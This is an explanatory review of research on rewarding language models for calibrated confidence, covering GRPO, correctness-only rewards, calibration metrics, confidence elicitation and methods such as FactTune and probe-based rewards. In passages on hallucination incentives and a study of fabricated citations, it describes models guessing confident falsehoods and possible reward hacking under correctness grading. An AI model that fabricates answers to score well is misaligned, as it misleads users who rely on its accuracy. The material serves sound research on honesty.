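# Confidence as a reinforcement-learning reward for factual accuracy and for refusing unknown questions

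## Why language models guess, and what a reward can change

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating. When a prompt asks for a fact that the model has no reliable record of, it often produces a fluent, specific falsehood, called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

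"I don't know" would have been the better output each time. One group of remedies tries to make that output more likely by adding to the model's training reward some measure of its confidence, a numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be right.

### How a reward changes a model

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text and then adjust it in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The model writes answers, and a grader scores them. The algorithm then makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and outputs with below-average rewards less probable (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025, *Uncalibrated Reasoning*). If the model never produces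 an output, that output receives no reward, so the algorithm does not make it more probable. This applies to "I don't know" as much as to a right answer.

Much of the work on confidence rewards uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics. An older method, PPO, needs a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of answers to the same question, scores each one, and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

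advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Every token of the answer receives this advantage. A positive value raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it, while a penalty term keeps the policy from drifting far from a reference model. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question, and their 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO with checked answers raises the probability of success above the reference model's. But Bereket and Leskovec found that dividing by the standard deviation drives probability forecasts to extremes.

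Most of this training rewards only right answers, usually with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In a group of five answers with one right, three wrong and one "I don't know", the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and the other four get −0.5 each, so training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as each wrong answer. If no answer in the group is right, all five rewards equal the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group doesn't change the model. Training therefore doesn't favor refusing over inventing an answer on the questions where refusing would be most useful.

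In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a two-way reward on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, which is equivalent to 1 and 0 after normalisation. Before training, the model answered 40.1% of questions on the CRAG benchmark correctly and 44.5% wrongly, and refused 15.4%. After training, it answered 42.8% correctly and 57.2% wrongly, and refused none. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points, while errors rose by 12.7 points.

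### The argument that grading for correctness makes guessing pay

Kalai and colleagues, three at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, explain why we should expect language models to guess. A revised version of their paper, which Georgia Tech announced as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

The errors begin in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues relate generating text to a sorting task in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. Any language model can do this task by calling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above some cut-off. They prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it missorts statements, minus some terms that are usually small. Spelling errors are rare because spelling follows patterns that make the sorting easy. Birthdays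 follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

That accounts for the ignorance. The reason it comes out as guessing and not as "I don't know" takes four premises:

1. After pretraining, a model faces many questions on which it is unsure.
2. The benchmarks that dominate the field give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine work this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, and may still place a refusal below a fair answer with false claims in it.
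3. Under such grading, refusing is never the best response.
4. Developers tune their models to score well on these benchmarks.

Post-training therefore favours models that guess.

The third premise is that guessing scores higher on average than refusing when a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or a refusal earns 0. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always guesses gets about 20 points and gives about 80 wrong answers, while one that always refuses gets no points and gives no wrong answers. Even at a 1% chance, a guess averages 0.01 points, and some answer always has a chance above zero of being right, whatever the model believes. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guess at 20% would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and refusing would score higher, which is why Kalai and colleagues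 want existing benchmarks to announce and apply a penalty for errors.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the point with two of the company's own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and refused 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and refused 52%. The older model had slightly higher accuracy across all questions, but only about 24% of the answers it gave were right, against 46% for the newer model. A table of accuracy alone would hide this difference. The comparison gives little evidence of its cause, because the two models differ in much besides their willingness to refuse.

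The fourth premise is the least well supported. It is a claim about how an industry behaves, and Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. But the argument does not depend on that premise when a developer trains directly on a correctness reward, because the benchmark's scoring rule and the training reward are then the same function. Wei and colleagues measured this case.

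### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that a language model has no uncertainty for an incentive to act on. In their view, a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, only extends patterns in text. They say its token probabilities reflect how common a wording is and carry no information about truth, and that it cannot withhold an output. They conclude that only an outside checker could stop hallucination. Their evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", a system that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces a refusal when the claim fails.

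The success of such a checker is not evidence about what a different reward would do. Ackermann and Emanuilov grant that "I don't know" is itself a sequence of tokens, so a reward can make it more common, but they doubt that the model would say it on the right questions. Results from Wei and colleagues count against that doubt. When they trained the same Llama model with a reward that ranked refusals above errors, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. If the extra refusals had been spread randomly across questions, right answers would have dropped to about 26%. The model therefore has some internal signal, though an imperfect one, of how likely it is to be right.

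Another objection is that hallucination is unavoidable whatever the incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. OpenAI replies that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. The two positions are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the truth as a hallucination, presumably including a refusal where an answer exists, whereas OpenAI counts only confident falsehoods.

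Better models alone will not solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues point out that their third premise also holds for a model with a search engine, because a guess still scores better than a refusal whenever the search fails to find the answer.

How much benchmarks contribute to hallucination is less clear. Many developers also train on a reward model, a network that imitates human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that if the reward model favours length and confidence over accuracy, the language model will learn to fabricate detail. Fixing the benchmarks would leave that incentive in place, though its strength is uncertain. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of human-feedback training on hallucination as still debated, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which such training reduced common misconceptions.

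In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested preregistered hypotheses about why released models fabricate citations. Across twelve open-weight checkpoints and 900 questions, the rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, but it was not, and models simply following requests for sources could explain the rise equally well. Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is the cause would require changing it during training. Wei and colleagues changed the reward, though for short factual answers rather than citations, and their work is better evidence that the reward matters.

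### Calibration and discrimination

To refuse the right questions, a model needs good confidence estimates, and their quality has two separate aspects, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Take ten questions, of which a model answers five correctly, and three ways of attaching confidence to the same ten answers.

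| Confidence in the ten answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 90% on five answers (four right), 30% on the other five (one right) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Model B: 50% on every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Model C: 95% on the five right answers, 85% on the five wrong ones | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error groups answers into bins by confidence. It is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size. Model A gets 80% of answers right in its 90% confidence bin and 20% right in its 30% bin. Both gaps are 0.10, so its expected calibration error is 0.10.

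The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Of Model A's five answers at 90% confidence, the four right ones add 0.01 each and the wrong one adds 0.81. Of its five answers at 30%, the right one adds 0.49 and the four wrong ones add 0.09 each. The total is 1.70, or 0.17 per answer. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right.

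AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Of Model A's 25 pairs, 16 are in the correct order, 8 are tied and 1 is reversed, so its AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Confidence assigned at random would average 0.50.

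With a cut-off at 50%, model A answers five of the ten questions, so its coverage is 50%. One of those answers is wrong, an error rate of 10% of all questions, and one of the refusals is an over-refusal, since the model had the right answer. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to refuse. Its confidence is 50% on every question and half its answers are right, so any cut-off makes it answer all ten questions or none. Model C is wildly overconfident, but a cut-off at 90% perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Relabelling the confidence values would correct C's overconfidence, but it would not separate B's right answers from its wrong ones.

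Calibration can also take little computation. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply refuse every question in it, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it can answer each one. Training on correctness alone tends to make calibration worse. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that standard reinforcement learning left models worse at estimating their own uncertainty than they were before.

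### Unknown questions, unanswerable questions and harmful requests

An unknown question has an answer that a particular model cannot reliably give, like the birthday above. An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer as posed, because it rests on a false premise, leaves out necessary information or concerns an open matter. People often conflate the two. For example, OpenAI's list of reasons why accuracy stays below 100% includes unavailable information and ambiguity alongside the limitations of small models, which a larger model may not share.

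Naboulsi's question set separates two kinds of question. Some ask for a publication or court opinion that exists but has only 2 to 49 citations, so a model has probably not memorised it. Others ask for a work that does not exist. Naboulsi checked this by searching four databases for similar titles and then testing whether the candidates had similar content.

Whether a question is unanswerable depends on the question and the state of the world, while whether it is unknown depends on the model, can change during training, and has to be tested. Wei and colleagues sample 256 answers to a question and call it unknown if none is right. This standard is strict, because a question the model had a 20% chance of answering correctly would get about 51 right answers and count as known. Under a correctness reward, a guess at an unknown question sometimes succeeds, and GRPO then reinforces it. Every response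 to an unanswerable question earns 0, so the model learns nothing from it unless the grader accepts a refusal as the right answer.

In research on confidence, "refusal" means declining a question because the model lacks a reliable answer, which many papers call "abstention". Refusing harmful requests is a separate matter. A model may be able to explain accurately how to make a nerve agent, and greater confidence would be no reason to comply.

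### Four ways to put confidence into the reward

The most direct way to use confidence in training is to make it the reward, reinforcing the answers a model is most sure of. This requires no answer key. Another way is to have the model state its confidence along with its answer, and reward it for stating high confidence when the answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong. The MIT group does this by adding a Brier score to the correctness reward. A developer can also set fixed rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, without measuring confidence, so that whether the model does better to answer or refuse depends on its chance of being right. Or the developer can measure confidence separately and use it to set the reward for refusing each question. A variant by Wei and colleagues, for example, rewards refusing only where all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

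## Ways of eliciting a model's confidence and what each one measures

All of these rewards except fixed payoffs need a measure of the model's confidence, called elicited confidence. A developer can get it by asking the model, by sampling several answers and comparing them, or by reading the probabilities and internal states that produce the text. Confidence that the model writes out as a number, such as "80%", is called stated confidence.

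These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. Suppose a small model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" twenty times. It writes "Canberra" (the correct answer) nine times, "It's Canberra" three times, "Sydney" six times and "Melbourne" twice.

### Asking the model

Asking for a percentage along with the answer takes the least computation, only a few extra tokens, and works on any model that writes text, including commercial models whose probabilities users can't see. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked for one guess or several, with the probabilities in the same reply or in a later turn. They also let models choose phrases such as "Almost certain", which they then converted into numbers. But a stated percentage is itself generated text, and may reflect how people usually talk about confidence. The model in the example might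 write "90%" after both "Canberra" and "Sydney".

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model its own answer and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). Measuring it takes one more short call if token probabilities are available, and repeated sampling if they are not. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration, and showing the model several of its own sampled answers for comparison helped on short-answer questions.

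Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly, a prediction they call P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as the target, which for the Australian question would be 12/20 = 0.6. They then added a small output layer to the model and fine-tuned the whole network. After training, computing a P(IK) score takes a single pass over the question, but the training needs a large set of questions with known answers.

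### Comparing repeated answers

Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the answer in question:

agreement = number of matching samples / number of samples

If the comparison ignores wording, agreement is 12/20 = 0.6 for "Canberra" and 6/20 = 0.3 for "Sydney". The compute required grows in proportion to the number of samples, and *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that each additional sample helps less than the one before.

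Free-form answers rarely match word for word. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore sort the samples into clusters by meaning. Two answers share a cluster if each one implies the other, given the question, and a smaller language model makes that judgement. The signal is the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how widely the probability is spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

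Here c runs over the clusters, and p(c) is the total probability of the answers in each. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces p(c) with the cluster's share of the samples. The example has shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. It would be 0 if all twenty answers meant the same and about 3.0 if all twenty differed in meaning. Without clustering, the entropy of the four wordings is higher, at 1.24, because the choice between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" also counts as uncertainty.

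Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question. Sorting the samples takes little compute compared with generating them. High entropy means low confidence, so entropy has to be converted into a confidence score. For instance, the 2026 paper *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* uses a score that is 1 at zero entropy and falls towards 0 as entropy rises.

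### Reading probabilities and internal states

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the probability of a whole answer comes free with the answer, for anyone with access to it:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 given token 1) × …

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, object that this measures uncertainty about the wording, while uncertainty about the claim is what matters. Based on the twenty samples, "It's Canberra" has a probability of about 0.15 and "Sydney" about 0.30, so the wrong answer looks twice as likely as the right one.

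Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, because each token multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1. A common correction takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If "It's" has a probability of 0.15 and "Canberra" always follows it, "It's Canberra" scores √(0.15 × 1) ≈ 0.39 and ranks above "Sydney". Kuhn and colleagues note that this correction has little theoretical justification. Another option is token entropy, which applies the entropy formula to all candidates for each next token and averages the results over the answer.

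In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason before answering. They averaged the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer and found them inflated, because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning and the final tokens only repeated it.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's hidden state, not its output, to predict whether an answer is right. The hidden state is the long list of numbers with which each layer represents the text so far. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. It takes very little compute to run but requires access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers for training. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) trains one probe to judge whether a statement is true and another to judge, from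 a question, whether the model will answer it truthfully.

PPO's reward-predicting network, called the value network, also gives a confidence score. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, read its output at the last token of the answer. The network learns by minimising the squared gap between its prediction v and the reward. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average squared gap is

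(v − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when v = p. In theory, then, the prediction approaches the chance of being right. A developer who already trains with PPO gets this number at no extra cost.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence about a question

Here are four of the signals for the Australian example, with shares of the samples standing in for the model's probabilities.

| Signal | "Canberra" | "It's Canberra" | "Sydney" |
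|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact wording | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Agreement, ignoring wording | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Target for P(IK) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Semantic entropy and P(IK) are computed for the question, so they are the same whichever answer the model gives. They can help decide whether to attempt the question. But once the model has written "Sydney", only a signal about that answer, such as agreement or P(True), can give it a lower score.

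P(IK) and agreement between repeated answers differ most clearly on questions with several right answers. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of naming a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random is right about three times in four, so its target for P(IK) is about 0.75 even if it doesn't know what "composite" means. Agreement can instead understate what a model knows. A model that knows dozens of composite numbers may seldom give the same one twice, so its agreement will be low even though every answer is right.

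P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for models in general rather than what this model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of equal size with different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On those that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's score therefore depends on its own knowledge, but the differences are small.

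P(IK), a model's estimated probability that it knows the answer to a question, changes when the prompt includes relevant information. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, a 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was added to the prompt. P(IK) carried over unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on trivia and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage.

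### How good the signals are without special training

Lin and colleagues were the first to get a language model to state calibrated confidence, which required fine-tuning GPT-3. They used about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. On new questions with several right answers, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, where lower is better, against 0.374 for the probability of the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division, token probability did better, scoring 0.104 against 0.155 for stated confidence. Giving the same confidence every time would have scored 0.153 on those problems.

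A year later, Tian and colleagues found that chatbots could state their confidence as fairly well-calibrated percentages without such fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 when it stated its confidence and 0.078 when the researchers estimated its confidence from agreement among ten sampled answers.

Xiong and colleagues also measured discrimination, with less favourable results. The stated percentages were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and GPT-4's average AUROC over eight datasets was only 0.627. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% right. Its calibration error was therefore just 0.064, but its confidence couldn't help identify the wrong answers because it was the same for all of them. Using agreement among five samples as the confidence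 measure raised GPT-3.5's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927, but the same method reached only 0.656 on questions about professional law.

Semantic entropy outperformed three other methods in early tests by its developers. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without clustering and 0.687 for a probe. The probe got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

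Small models are still bad at stating their confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B, without further training, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance, and an expected calibration error of 0.53. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. Entropy computed from their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

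Larger models now do much better, at least on trivia. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude and 0.956 for DeepSeek, while agreement with three further samples had only 0.790 and 0.765. This reverses the ranking that Xiong and colleagues found on mathematics, but the evidence is thin because the models made only eight and nine errors, and three samples allow only four agreement scores, so many answers tie.

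Some recent models still state their confidence poorly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five had worse Brier scores than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Some questions were practically impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The stronger models tended to state 25% on these, which is the right confidence for a guess among four options.

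In another test, reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Confidence about whole questions shows a similar pattern on problems near the limit of what models can solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then estimate its chance on each. The estimates were far too high, but more often than not they were higher for the conjectures it went on to settle.

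Rankings of models by calibration need care, because a more accurate model scores better even if its confidence is no more informative. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this for a model that states the same confidence q every time and gets a share a of its answers right. Its Brier score is

q² + a(1 − 2q)

A model that states 95% confidence in every answer gets a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.36 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.09 if it is right 90% of the time, though in both cases its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Yang and colleagues compared real models at matched accuracy, the model that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated one. Some of the apparent progress in calibration since 2022 may therefore be progress in accuracy. The AUROC figures from Meyer and colleagues are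 less open to this problem, since a model that states the same confidence for every answer gets 0.50 at any accuracy.

Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request, though less so in larger models (*Calibration Is Not Enough*, 2026). Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in equivalent ways, for example by requesting the chance that an answer was wrong instead of right. Rewording the request moved the stated confidence across an 80% cut-off for between 4% and 9% of the answers. A system that refuses to answer below that cut-off would have changed its decision on those questions.

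### Why a consistent misconception looks like knowledge

If all twenty samples in the example had said "Sydney", agreement would be 1 and semantic entropy 0, the same as for a model that always answers "Canberra". Both signals depend only on how the model spreads its probability over answers, not on whether the answers are correct. A thousand samples would measure that spread more precisely but wouldn't reveal the mistake. The probability of the answer's tokens has the same weakness, because repeated sampling estimates that probability.

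Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They exclude consistent errors that a model has learned from its training data. Such errors are not rare. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight recurred in all three further samples.

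Asking the model for its confidence can catch some of these errors. DeepSeek's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956. That figure could hardly have exceeded 0.78 if the model had been at least as confident in those four errors as in its right answers. Results were less encouraging for older models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Tian and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.445 for agreement among GPT-4's answers and 0.350 for its stated confidence, both many times higher than on ordinary trivia.

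Probes, P(IK) and value networks have an advantage here because they learn from graded answers. "Sydney" counts as wrong under the answer key even if the model gives it consistently, so they can learn to assign it low confidence. This works only to the extent that later misconceptions resemble those in the training questions.

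## Rewarding the answers a model is most confident in

When confidence is the only reward, the model answers a question several times and a program measures its confidence in each answer. Training then makes the more confident answers more probable, without checking whether any of them are correct.

One of the method's three premises is that a model's more confident answers are more often right. The AUROC figures above support this for trivia and school maths, but they pool answers to many questions, while training compares answers to the same question. A model that is confident on easy questions and unsure on hard ones can have a good AUROC without being more confident in the right answer to any particular question. Semantic entropy would be useless as a reward for short answers because it gives every answer to a question the same value, which makes every advantage zero.

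Training also has to move probability towards the confident answers. In the Australian example, suppose the reward is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. The twelve samples that name Canberra each get a GRPO advantage of about +0.8, and the other eight each get about −1.2. If twelve samples had named Sydney instead, those samples would have got the +0.8.

The remaining premise is that the gain carries over to new questions. Learning to say "Canberra" more consistently doesn't teach a model the capital of Kazakhstan. But a habit could carry over, such as leaving out details the model is unsure of, and so could a way of working through problems.

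### Scoring a text by agreement on its claims

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, applied the idea to paragraphs of fact, which are slow to check by hand. They cite a figure of about nine minutes for a professional to check one short biography. Their method, FactTune, works as follows:

1. Llama-1-7B, a small open model, writes ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. It also writes six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
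2. GPT-3.5 splits each text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
3. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The wording has to be narrow. If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", some samples might say "basketball", and the disagreement would have nothing to do with ignorance.
4. Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that use the same words. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group.
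5. The text's score is the average over its claims.
6. For every two texts written for the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred text. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people give up to 13,320 pairs.
7. The model trains on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation).

Step 4 does not compare the sampled answers with the claim. If 19 of the 20 answers are "cello", a claim that Ma plays the cello and a claim that he plays the flute both score 0.95. The score therefore rewards a text for keeping to subjects on which the model answers consistently. This usually favours true claims too, since a model that nearly always answers "cello" will rarely write "flute".

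DPO minimises this loss on each pair:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(other) / π_ref(other)] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to a text, π_ref is the probability from the starting model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the other text, and β controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

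DPO trains a model offline, on texts and preferences that exist before training begins. It has the same goal as reinforcement learning, a high reward with limited drift from the starting model, but the model doesn't generate new answers to be scored during training. In the experiments on Llama-2-7B, both the texts and the confidence scores came from Llama-1, so Llama-2 was learning from another model's confidence.

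A second version of FactTune does check whether claims are true, replacing steps 3 and 4 with a small model that compares each claim with a Wikipedia article. It scores a text by the share of claims that the article supports. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per text for Llama-2-7B, on people and conditions not in the training set.

| Llama-2-7B | Biographies: right / wrong | Share right | Medical answers: right / wrong | Share right |
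|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate the sample texts | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's own chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| FactTune with confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
| FactTune with Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that FactTune cut the share of wrong claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers, compared with the chat version. Those figures are for the Wikipedia version. The same calculation gives 39% and 19% for the confidence version.

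The confidence version improved mostly by removing claims. In Llama-1's biographies, wrong claims fell from 12.2 to 2.9 per text and right ones from 13.8 to 10.6, roughly halving the total. The Wikipedia version cut wrong claims to 3.8 and raised right ones to 14.8. On medical questions, confidence training increased Llama-1's right claims but also slightly increased its wrong ones, from 6.3 to 6.9.

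The comparison somewhat favors the Wikipedia version, because the automatic checker that graded the results had also supplied that version's training scores. Human raters confirmed the Wikipedia version's gains, judging 85% of the claims in Llama-1's biographies correct, up from 58%. They didn't rate the confidence version, so its results come only from the automatic checker.

### Scoring claims with P(True) or a probe

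*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of this design but scores each claim with P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "true" when shown its own answer. P(True) rates the claim itself, so "flute" can score lower than "cello". The model then trains with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring texts over the rest.

Using P(True) without first training the model to check its answers raised the share of correct claims in Llama-2-7B's biographies only from 40.5% to 42.7%. Zhang and colleagues then trained the self-check. They sampled answers to about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and a collection of multiple-choice tasks, compared them with the known answers, and trained the model to label the correct ones true. This raised the share to 46.5%. The larger gain therefore relied on known answers, though to other questions. The number of wrong claims per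 biography also rose, from 12.7 to 14.4, while correct ones rose from 8.8 to 12.1.

Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, are relevant to refusal because the test counts a reply such as "I have no comment" as true but uninformative. Training on the unimproved P(True) lowered Llama-2's share of true replies from 50.4% to 44.5%, while replies that were both true and informative rose from 39.0% to 41.1%. True but uninformative replies must therefore have dropped from 11.4% to 3.4%. In net terms, about a quarter of the lost replies became informative true answers and three quarters became false ones.

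This would be expected when the first premise fails. On a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, the unimproved P(True) had an AUROC of 0.51, about chance. The improved version had an AUROC of 0.59, and training on it raised the share of true replies to 55.1%. With Llama-1, training on either version raised that share, although the starting figures come from earlier papers and may not be fully comparable.

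Zhang and colleagues also reran FactTune's confidence version with far fewer prompts. Wrong claims in Llama-2's biographies rose from 12.7 to 16.2 per text, and correct claims rose from 8.8 to 12.6. Zhang and colleagues blame the small number of prompts, which is plausible. Still, the large drop in wrong claims that Tian and colleagues found may not be easy to reproduce.

A probe can take the place of the self-check. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's long answers as supported or hallucinated, and a probe learned to predict those labels from Gemma's hidden states. When the probe flags a claim, the system asks Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Another probe estimates whether the retraction or correction solves the problem. The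 reward is this second probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance. Training uses ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new attempts. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training can't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but it keeps the probes running while the model writes, inserts corrections into the text, and picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The trained model alone produced 10% fewer hallucinations. That gain is small, but it didn't come from making fewer claims, since each answer still had about 63.

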